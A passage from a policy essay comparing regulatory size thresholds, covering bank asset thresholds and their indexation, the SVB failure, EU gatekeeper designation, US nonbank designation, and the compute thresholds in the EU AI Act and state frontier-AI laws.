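| $700 billion | $885 billion | $993 billion |

A bank with $130 billion in assets would therefore stay above the lowest threshold under one index and fall below it under the other.

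The starting date also matters. Vivek Juneja, a J.P. Morgan analyst quoted in Banking Dive, found that GDP had grown 49% since the end of 2018, the year Congress changed the law. That would raise a $100 billion threshold to $149 billion. Starting a year earlier adds $7 billion, almost half as much as switching from consumer prices to GDP.

### Methods already in use

| Threshold | Follows | When it changes | Result so far |
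|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification | Gross national product | Every year | $53.1 million in 2005, $134 million in 2026 (+152%) |
| Community Reinvestment Act, small bank | Consumer prices | Every year | $1 billion in 2005, $1.649 billion in 2026 (+65%) |
| EU very large platform | EU population | When the population has changed by 5% | 45 million, unchanged |
| Dodd-Frank, $10 billion | Nothing | When Congress acts | $10 billion since 2010 |

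Asset-size thresholds under the Community Reinvestment Act are adjusted using the CPI-W, an index of the prices urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. They rose by 2.51% for 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies release annual asset-size thresholds under Community Reinvestment Act regulations* (2025). If the merger threshold had followed the same index since 2005, it would now be about $88 million. Deals between $88 million and $134 million don't require notification only because Congress tied the merger threshold to gross national product instead.

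That choice is questionable for mergers in small local markets, where growth in the national economy doesn't necessarily add competitors. If a dialysis clinic cost $4 million in 2005 and clinic prices have since risen with consumer prices, a clinic now costs $6.6 million. At those prices, a company could buy 13 clinics in one deal without notifying anyone in 2005, and it can buy 20 now.

The EU keeps its platform threshold at about a tenth of its population. The European Commission must recalculate the threshold once the population has risen or fallen by at least 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million, to roughly 470 million or 425 million. The threshold may therefore stay at 45 million for many years.

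Nominal GDP has roughly doubled since Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, so the law's $10 billion threshold now applies to banks about half as large relative to the economy. The regulators who wrote the 2019 bank rules said they intended to adjust the thresholds periodically for economic growth (*Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing*, 2026), but seven years later they have not done so.

### Prices or national income?

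In March, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller supported indexing thresholds to nominal GDP in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026). He argues that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy. If a bank and the economy both grow by 5%, the bank is no more dangerous than before. But if the threshold rose only with consumer prices, the bank would still move towards stricter rules whenever the economy grew in real terms.

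Waller also objects to the contents of the CPI-W. Housing, transport and food account for around half of it, but banks also finance machinery, software and new technology. Indexing to GDP does not require choosing a basket of goods.

For example, Waller says that Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1930 with $6 billion in assets, the size of a community bank today. The date seems too early, since the bank reached that size only in the late 1940s, but the example still supports the argument when the date is corrected. US GDP in the late 1940s was about $270 billion, so $6 billion was 2.2% of it, equivalent to roughly $700 billion now. Adjusting only for consumer prices gives about $80 billion, which would put the largest bank of its time below every threshold in the 2019 framework.

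Nominal GDP is a good index for a threshold meant to identify banks whose failure could damage the economy, but many thresholds exist to spare small firms a fixed cost. In Bradford's formula, the cut-off is that fixed cost divided by the net benefit of regulating each unit of size. If compliance has a fixed cost of $10 million a year and regulation brings a net benefit of one cent a year per $100 of assets, the cut-off is $100 billion. Inflation does not change the benefit per dollar of assets, but it raises the pay of compliance staff. If their pay makes up the whole fixed cost and rises by 30%, the cut-off should rise to $130 billion. Wages usually grow faster than prices but more slowly than GDP, which also grows when more people work. A wage index would therefore suit such a threshold better than either index that regulators are considering.

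### The proposals of 2026

When Bowman suggested nominal GDP in January, she called it "a simple solution", but she also questioned whether regulators should classify banks by assets alone, without considering their business models and risks. In June, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked the Federal Reserve to raise the thresholds to account for growth and inflation since 2019, index them automatically, and reconsider the number of categories, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026).

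According to 许's summary of a September Reuters report, a GDP adjustment might raise the $700 billion threshold to about $960 billion (37%) and the $100 billion threshold for some requirements to about $150 billion (50%). A single index would raise both by the same percentage, so at least one figure must reflect a different starting date, rounding or a deliberate choice.

The banks closest to $700 billion are U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist. Juneja believes U.S. Bancorp has been selling and securitising assets to delay reaching that size. At the lower end, Synchrony and Flagstar would fall below the large-bank threshold if it rose with GDP, according to *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*.

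The Federal Reserve can change only the requirements it added itself. These include the whole $700 billion category, and the capital planning, liquidity and reporting rules for banks with $100 billion in assets. Changing the $250 billion threshold or the stress tests that begin at $100 billion would take an act of Congress.

The Federal Reserve is considering an automatic five-year adjustment that would reflect both inflation and growth, 杨 reports in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛*. Bowman said in October that the Board would take up the new thresholds later in the year, but on 1 December the Federal Reserve was still developing the proposal, according to EconoTimes.

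The FDIC has moved faster. On 25 June, it proposed raising the size at which a bank counts as "large" for deposit insurance premiums from $10 billion to $30 billion, and adjusting that threshold for inflation every four years. It also proposed raising the size at which banks must file plans for their own failure from $50 billion to $100 billion. Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions* (2026) adds that the FDIC has already excused all banks from filing these plans in October 2026 and in 2027 while it finishes the rule.

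The FDIC says raising the premium threshold to $30 billion would preserve it in real terms. This is hard to believe, because tripling the threshold would match the rise in consumer prices since the mid-1980s, but the FDIC charged every bank the same rate until 1993. Most of the increase is therefore a decision to treat more banks as small. The proposal to raise the $50 billion threshold for failure plans is closer to a true adjustment, because that threshold dates from 2012 and nominal GDP has roughly doubled since then.

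Little of this is in force. *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026), an article for the American Bankers Association, lists what regulators have done so far. In November 2025, the FDIC adopted a rule that indexes several thresholds for smaller banks, including those for audits and internal controls. In March 2026, the banking agencies proposed new capital rules that would index various dollar amounts, using a three-year average of nominal GDP for the largest banks' surcharge and the CPI-W for the other rules.

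The House of Representatives has also passed the Main Street Capital Access Act. The version introduced in January would have tied asset thresholds to nominal GDP. The version that passed instead creates a process for regulators to study and update the thresholds, and does not prescribe an index.

### Why some people oppose higher thresholds

Critics of bank mergers fear that higher thresholds would lead medium-sized banks to merge, which would reduce competition and leave more very large banks. Supporters also expect mergers, but welcome them. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in the past decade, and lawyers told Reuters that many had been holding back because of the thresholds. But the evidence from the $10 billion threshold suggests that some of these banks may only be waiting for a merger large enough to justify the cost of crossing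 a threshold.

Indexation also preserves any mistake in the original number. Mondres defends it as a way to preserve lawmakers' earlier judgement, but that helps only if the judgement was sound. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other opponents think Congress and the Federal Reserve set the thresholds too high in 2018 and 2019, and their main evidence is the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

### Silicon Valley Bank

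In 2018, Congress raised the automatic threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide how strict to be with banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve did so in 2019 with the tailoring rule, which created its four categories.

SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total deposits, and most of its depositors were technology companies backed by venture capital. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California closed the bank on 10 March.

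The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its own review that April, names four causes. SVB's managers failed to control its risks, supervisors underestimated those risks, and when supervisors found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The fourth was the tailoring rule, which lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements, together with a shift towards gentler supervision. SVB became subject to tougher standards in 2021, but it had a long transition period, and supervisors hesitated to hold it to large-bank standards early.

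According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The evidence on liquidity supports both statements. Under the old rules, SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The new rules exempted a bank of its size unless it had $50 billion in short-term market funding. SVB passed that amount only in December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, and failed before even a reduced version of the requirement applied.

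Jabberwocking, a blog that doubts the rule change mattered much, quotes the review's estimate that SVB would have been about 9% short of the old requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. These shortfalls are small compared with the run, in which depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion, two-thirds of the bank's assets, in two days. No bank could have met those withdrawals from a reserve designed for an ordinary crisis.

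However, the 9% estimate is based on SVB's actual balance sheet. Under the old requirement, the bank would have had to hold more liquid assets or report a breach, and either might have forced it to deal with its problems in 2022.

The old stress tests would probably not have helped. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that SVB never took one, because it had only recently reached $100 billion and banks of that size took the test every two years. Even if SVB had taken the 2022 test, the severe scenario assumed that interest rates would fall, so it would have missed the risk from rising rates that ruined the bank.

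Readers disagree about what the official reviews found. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal say that both the Federal Reserve and its inspector general considered the tailoring rule a key cause. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) says the inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only during the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Even this narrower finding is significant, because the 2018 law had removed banks of exactly that size from the tougher rules.

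Bowman commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm, and announced its first findings in September 2026. The review concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that tailoring did not cause their delay, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable* (Once, 2026). It attributed the delay to a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. Older evidence gives this some support. A study after the 2008 crisis had already found supervisors too deferential and too slow to decide, as bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*.

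Warren called the Starling report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". She and Blumenthal had objected to the choice of firm because Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rule, had chaired another Starling report. The Federal Reserve has not released the full review, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Even if the review is right that tailoring did not slow the supervisors down, tailoring still reduced the liquidity and capital that SVB had to hold.

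The higher threshold probably made SVB weaker and delayed closer supervision, but the bank might well have failed anyway. Either way, its failure is a poor argument against indexation. If Congress had tied the original $50 billion to nominal GDP in 2010, the threshold would have been about $70 billion in 2019, almost exactly SVB's size. The bank would have passed it soon afterwards, because it tripled in size in two years. Congress instead multiplied the threshold by five, when GDP had grown by less than 40%.

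### Three ways to change the number

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexation | Every year or every few years | High, because anyone can estimate the next figure | Mainly when lawmakers choose the index and starting date |
| Scheduled review | On a set date, if the law gives one | The date is known but the result is not | At every review |
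| New legislation | Often slow: 25 years for merger notification | Low | High, and the change can be of any size |

An automatic index works best with frequent adjustments. Suppose the economy and a bank both grow by 5% a year, and the bank starts with $90 billion when the threshold is $100 billion. With yearly adjustments, the bank never crosses the threshold. With an adjustment only every five years, as Bowman suggests, it reaches $104 billion in the third year and becomes subject to the tougher rules. In the fifth year, the threshold rises to $128 billion and the bank, now at $115 billion, falls below it, having built expensive systems for two years of use. Averaging GDP over three years, as in the surcharge proposal, would smooth out a recession without creating such jumps.

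Lobbying continues under indexation, but it concentrates on a few technical choices. In the 2026 debate over whether to index to GDP or consumer prices, for example, the choice determines whether a bank with $130 billion in assets is above the threshold. Once the formula is settled, a bank that wants a different threshold has to persuade officials to reopen it, and any increase it wins is easy to compare with what the formula would have given.

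A scheduled review can account for things an index cannot, such as a bank run that spreads faster than regulators thought possible. But officials may postpone it, as the unfulfilled promise of 2019 suggests. They would find it harder to neglect if the law set a deadline and required them to publish their reasons, though firms near the threshold would have the most to gain from influencing the review.

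Legislation is the slowest and least predictable method. Congress left the merger threshold unchanged from 1976 to 2001, then more than tripled it at once, and many more competitors merged without review. But a legislature, unlike a formula, can decide that the original number was wrong or that the law should count something else. The EPA tried to make that decision for greenhouse gases, but lost in court because Congress had not given it the power.

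## When can a regulator depart from the number?

The EPA lost its greenhouse gas case because Congress had fixed the tonnages and given the agency no power to depart from them. The EU's threshold for platforms is also an automatic trigger, and the Commission must designate any platform that has 45 million users in the EU. A legislature can instead create a rebuttable presumption, which lets a firm above the number try to prove that it should not be designated. It can also let the regulator designate a firm below the number if the firm meets stated criteria, or give the regulator criteria and no number.

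The EU's rules for dominant technology companies let regulators cover a company below the threshold or exempt one above it. The American statute on large financial firms that aren't banks sets no numerical threshold, and its use has depended heavily on who is in office.

### The thresholds for gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) covers "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers online. It applies to ten kinds of service, including search engines, messaging apps and cloud computing. A gatekeeper must, for example, let users take their data to a competitor and let sellers charge less on other sites.

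A gatekeeper has to meet three conditions, and the act presumes each of them from numbers.

| Condition | Presumed if the company has |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
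| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all of these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company, which has six months to comply once designated. The act forbids companies from splitting a service to stay below the thresholds.

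### Arguing against the presumption

A company above the thresholds can argue that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the conditions. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption that it meets them, the Commission may reject the arguments within the same 45 working days. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it should try to finish in five months.

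ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried in 2023 to avoid being designated a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and failed. Its turnover in the EU was low, but it met the thresholds because its worldwide market value exceeded €75 billion and TikTok had enough users. ByteDance argued that its value came mainly from China, that many TikTok users also used other networks, and that TikTok was a challenger whose main features Meta and Alphabet had copied.

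The General Court rejected all of this in July 2024, for reasons summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). The court reasoned that ByteDance's high market value and many European users showed that it could afford to expand and earn money from those users. TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but it had since reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, despite the copies. The court found some errors in the Commission's assessment but held that they did not affect the outcome.

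ByteDance appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission answered that particular groups might still depend on TikTok. The percentages partly support that answer, because even for a service with the minimum 45 million users, the remaining 20% to 30% would be 9 to 13.5 million people.

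In October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require a company's arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility". ByteDance wanted raising doubts to be enough. Biondi's standard is stricter than that but doesn't require near certainty. The opinion does not bind the court and addresses only part of the appeal.

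Other companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate services that met the numbers. In February 2024, after investigations lasting about five months, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing. Few European businesses relied on iMessage to reach customers, and Bing had competed with Google since 2009 without gaining more than a small share of searches. *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critical study by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), points out that the Commission also accepted the arguments against designating Gmail and Outlook.com.

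These decisions suggest that the strict wording is less harsh in practice. ByteDance had a weaker case than Microsoft because TikTok's size was itself evidence that it was important to businesses, whereas Bing's user count did not show how much larger its main competitor was.

### Changing the service at the last minute

On 31 July 2023 Meta limited how many listings each user could publish on Facebook Marketplace, its online classifieds service. This removed the criterion the Commission had been using to identify business users. The Commission still designated Marketplace five weeks later, relying on data from the previous three years.

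The General Court annulled the Marketplace part of Meta's designation in June 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23*, 2026). The court found that the Commission should have considered the facts as they stood on the day of its decision, and that it had not analysed how Meta's change affected the service. The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had withdrawn Marketplace's status a year earlier (Desmarais and Hajdari, *EU court partially sides with Meta*, 2026).

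A company can now change its service just before the decision and force the Commission to study the change. This weakens one protection against avoidance, because a threshold that looks back over three years should be hard to escape at short notice. Studying the change is reasonable if it is real. For example, a classifieds site that drives out professional sellers is no longer much of a gateway for businesses. But the Commission has only 45 working days to tell a lasting change from one that the company will reverse.

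The court ruled against Meta on Messenger, allowing the Commission to count users who also use Facebook. A company with several overlapping services therefore cannot subtract the overlap to bring one of them below 45 million users.

### Designating a service below the numbers

The act also requires the Commission to designate a company that misses the thresholds but meets the three conditions. No presumption applies in this case, so the Commission has to prove each condition in a market investigation, which it should try to finish within 12 months. It can consider the company's size, the number of users, how hard it is for them to switch to a competitor, and advantages from data or from owning related services.

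The Commission first used this power in April 2024, on the iPad's operating system. The departure from the numbers was small. ICLE reports that the iPad had about eleven times the required number of business users and close to 45 million end users, a number that was likely to increase.

Cloud computing was a much larger departure. Amazon and Microsoft easily met the financial thresholds, but their cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, met neither user threshold. These services rent out computing power, mostly under contracts with whole companies, which makes individual users hard to count, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). Someone who books a hotel on a site that runs on AWS may never know that Amazon is involved.

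The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it did so because they are the EU's two largest cloud providers and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses depend on them to serve consumers, and their proprietary technology makes it hard to leave. Investment in AI services reinforces these advantages. The companies have until June 2027 to comply.

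Before the final decisions, ICLE argued that the Commission was confusing a gateway with an important input. A shop needs electricity and payroll software but does not reach its customers through them. The argument has force, because evidence that customers cannot easily leave AWS shows that they depend on Amazon, but not that Amazon controls access to anyone else. But the act lists cloud computing by name. If only a visible channel to consumers could count, hardly any cloud service would qualify, and the listing would be pointless. ICLE accepts that the act can cover cloud services in principle.

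The choice of companies is harder to defend. Kirkwood gives worldwide market shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud, so Google is as far behind Microsoft as Microsoft is behind Amazon, though the European shares may differ. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Microsoft complained regulators had ignored Google's growing power and that Amazon said it would sue. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* supported designating AWS and Azure but also called for an investigation of Google Cloud.

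It is also unclear how much the designations will achieve. Kirkwood notes that few of the act's duties were written with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether they suit the industry. British regulators examined the same two companies and accepted voluntary commitments instead, according to ICLE.

### A power with no number

In 2008 the US government had to rescue AIG, an insurance company that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by letting the Financial Stability Oversight Council put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The council is a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, and the decision needs the votes of two-thirds of its members, including the secretary.

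The Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. The Dodd-Frank Act lists factors for the council to consider, such as debt, size and ties to other firms, but sets no threshold. In 2012 the council added one as a first screen. It would look more closely at companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and also exceeded one of five other limits, such as $20 billion of debt. Companies that met these criteria were not automatically designated.

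| Company | Designated | Released | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council decided that a failure would no longer threaten stability |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold more than half its assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council reassessed the risk |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court struck down the designation |

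MetLife, a life insurer, was the only one of the four to sue. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer found two main faults in the council's designation of the company. In its 2012 guidance, the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife was in distress and considered only what would follow, without explaining the change. It had also refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

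As in the Marketplace case, the regulator lost because of how it had reasoned, and the judge did not find that MetLife was safe. The council had issued guidance to make a vague power predictable, and the judge held the council to that guidance.

The guidance has changed with each administration since. In 2019 the council dropped its numerical screen and said it would first try to deal with risky activities across a whole industry. It would designate a company only after assessing how likely the company was to fail and finding that the benefits of designation justified the costs. In 2023, under President Biden, the council removed those conditions but made no designations. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent turned the council towards easing rules that hold back economic growth.

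### Why a power goes unused

The changes in guidance cannot fully explain why the council stopped designating companies, since it made no designations even under the more permissive version. The losses from designation are also easier to see than the benefits. A designated company knows exactly what it has lost and can afford good lawyers, while the public gets a lower chance of a crisis, which nobody can observe. Officials who designate a company must defend a long written record in court, but they usually don't have to explain a failure to act.

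The Treasury secretary must also vote for any designation, so one unwilling administration can leave the power unused for years. Even an administration that wants to use it may run out of time, since the first designations came three years after Congress passed the law.

The EU's process for designating companies below the thresholds has some of the same weaknesses. The Commission must designate a company that meets the conditions, but it can choose whether to open the investigation needed to establish that. It has designated only three services this way since 2023. Competition authorities have also rarely used their powers to call in small mergers.

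An unused power may still affect companies that fear it. GE Capital reduced the danger it posed by selling assets, and in January 2016 MetLife announced plans to separate much of its American retail business, citing its regulatory burden. Such effects are difficult to measure across an industry because economists detect avoidance by looking for companies bunched below a threshold, which they can't do when there is no threshold.

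### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Usual subject of lawsuits | Consistency between firms | How a firm can avoid it | Where political pressure falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Fast, if everyone agrees what to count | The count and the definitions | High | Stay just below the number | On legislators, when they set the number |
| Rebuttable presumption | 45 working days, plus about five months for a strong rebuttal | Whether the firm is an exception | Fairly high | Stay below, or change the service | On the regulator, over exceptions |
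| Designation below the number | About a year | Whether the regulator proved its case | Lower | Become less important, or lobby | On the choice of whom to investigate |
| Designation with no number | Often more than a year | Reasoning, costs and procedure | Lowest | Become less risky, or lobby | On every decision, including release |

A presumption lets a regulator act much faster. The cloud investigations took 55 weeks, compared with about nine for a designation based on the numbers. ByteDance's lawsuit has lasted three years, but in February 2024 the General Court refused to suspend the company's duties while the case continued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance TikTok application for an interim order*. An automatic trigger is not always quicker than a presumption, since the wait over ChatGPT lasted ten months.

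A regulator can also answer accusations of bias more easily when it has followed a numerical threshold. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies. For most gatekeepers, the Commission can reply that it applied the same thresholds to ByteDance, a Chinese company. It cannot say this about AWS and Azure, because it chose to investigate them and leave out Google Cloud.

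The best argument for letting regulators depart from a threshold is that legislators cannot always count the right thing. Two companies with about half of the world's cloud market fell below the EU's thresholds because those thresholds count individual users, and the two companies sell to businesses. Bing met the same thresholds, though it posed little danger to competition. A purely automatic law would have exempted the cloud companies and regulated Bing until legislators amended it. Discretion also makes a law harder to game, since a company cannot escape regulation just by staying below the threshold.

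The best argument against discretion is the American council's record. Congress never repealed the council's power over nonbanks, yet a court ruling and a few votes left no company subject to it. If the law had automatically covered every nonbank above some size, a later administration that disagreed would have had to get a new law passed or openly refuse to enforce the old one. That rule would have been more stable, but it might also have covered companies that posed no danger, which would have paid for supervision they did not need.

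The EU's combination of thresholds and discretion limits both risks. If the Commission stopped paying attention to companies below the thresholds, it would still have to designate those above them, and a company such as Microsoft could still win an exception for a service like Bing. Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. ByteDance had to show why it should be exempt and could not, whereas in the MetLife case the council had to justify including the company and lost.

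## Which lessons carry over to AI?

The EU's AI Act combines a threshold with discretion, much as the EU's rules for gatekeepers do. It presumes that a model above the threshold is risky but lets the developer argue otherwise, and it lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as risky. American states have instead chosen thresholds that apply automatically.

### The thresholds in AI law

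| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from attackers | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish basic facts about each model and report safety incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 |
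| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports; large developers also register and pay a fee | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Similar, with a yearly outside audit of large developers | In stages from 2027 |

The EU threshold is a stand-in for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold has these capabilities by presenting evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel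 of scientists (Article 51, reproduced by activeMind.legal).

California's SB 53 (2025) covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York first defined large developers by their total spending on compute, with a minimum of $100 million. In March 2026 it switched to California's revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Suppose a start-up spends $300 million on compute to train a model large enough to be covered, but has no revenue yet. The first version would have counted it as a large developer, but the current one does not. Grail fell below the EU's merger thresholds for the same reason. The start-up must still report safety incidents, but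 the penalty clause in the amendments published by the New York State Senate (2026) names only large developers.

Congress may replace all three state laws. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate text was still under negotiation in mid-September. The state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

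### Who has argued from the precedents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites, mentions the $250 billion bank threshold as an example of normal practice. It concludes that an AI threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers resemble banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because they take years to develop and a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer can likewise cause harm by failing to guard its research secrets or vet its staff, and neither failure is a property of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan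 suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

Their argument about what the duties should cover is persuasive, and the state laws partly follow it by requiring large developers to describe their security and internal governance. But a company near their $1 billion threshold could dispute which of its projects count, because their sample definition covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Zalando and the European Commission had a similar dispute over which visitors to count.

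*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the Basel bank rules and recommends moving thresholds, partly because developers could time their releases around a fixed one. The Basel rules give reason to doubt that this would work, because banks near a threshold still shrank in December even though G-SIB scores depend on a worldwide total that changes every year. A moving threshold would also make it harder for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply.

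Other writers debate training compute on its own merits. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy but think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They would use compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, and use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. Merger notification works similarly, since the price of a deal determines whether it must be reported to the authorities but not whether they block it.

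In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds as an imperfect way for regulators to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. They accept that developers could exploit loopholes and propose ways to close them.

### Estimating compute before training

Like a plant's potential to emit, training compute can be worked out before the thing exists:

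training compute = chips × top speed × time × share of top speed achieved.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. At that speed, 50,000 A100s could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is above the American threshold. If they averaged 40% of top speed, they would perform only 4.9 × 10^25 and stay below it.

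The Clean Air Act counts what a plant could emit at full capacity, unless its owner accepts an enforceable limit. The AI laws instead count the operations that a developer has used or intends to use. This avoids covering developers for capacity they never use, but it makes coverage depend partly on their plans. Under the EU rules, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large training runs require developers to allocate compute well in advance. An American developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then extends it past 10^26 becomes covered partway through the run.

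Training compute also differs from emissions because it only accumulates. A plant can cut its emissions next year, and a bank can temporarily shrink its balance sheet for 31 December, but a developer cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model, so it cannot use window dressing to get below a compute threshold.

False reporting is a risk in AI regulation too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips could confirm how much computing power a customer used. That would provide a second record, like the social security data that exposed false reporting by French firms, but it would not cover developers that use their own data centres.

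Illinois requires audits only of large developers that are above the compute line, so an AI developer that falsely claims to be below it would avoid the audit. Similarly, French workers without a works council struggle to prove that they are entitled to one.

### Splitting a model's compute

A developer could divide its compute between stages of training, between models or between companies.

Pre-training, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text. Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the results of its own attempts at tasks. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the later stages usually used about 1% as much and downstream companies often repeat them. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that the later stages made up 10% to 20% of total compute, and expected that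 share to grow.

Legislators were right to count computation after pre-training rather than follow Heim and Koessler on this point. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the American threshold, but a rule that counted only pre-training would not cover the model. All three states count the later stages, and the EU act's preamble also counts the generation of synthetic training data. Harder questions remain, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's question of whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point.

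Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a larger gap. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with a small part of the compute. New York's original text, published by the New York State Senate, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments removed that clause. A state might still count the original compute when a developer compresses its own model, since compression arguably modifies "a preceding foundation model", but distillation can start with a new model. The EU's guidelines go further, at least on whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant qualifies if the larger model behind it did, but the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

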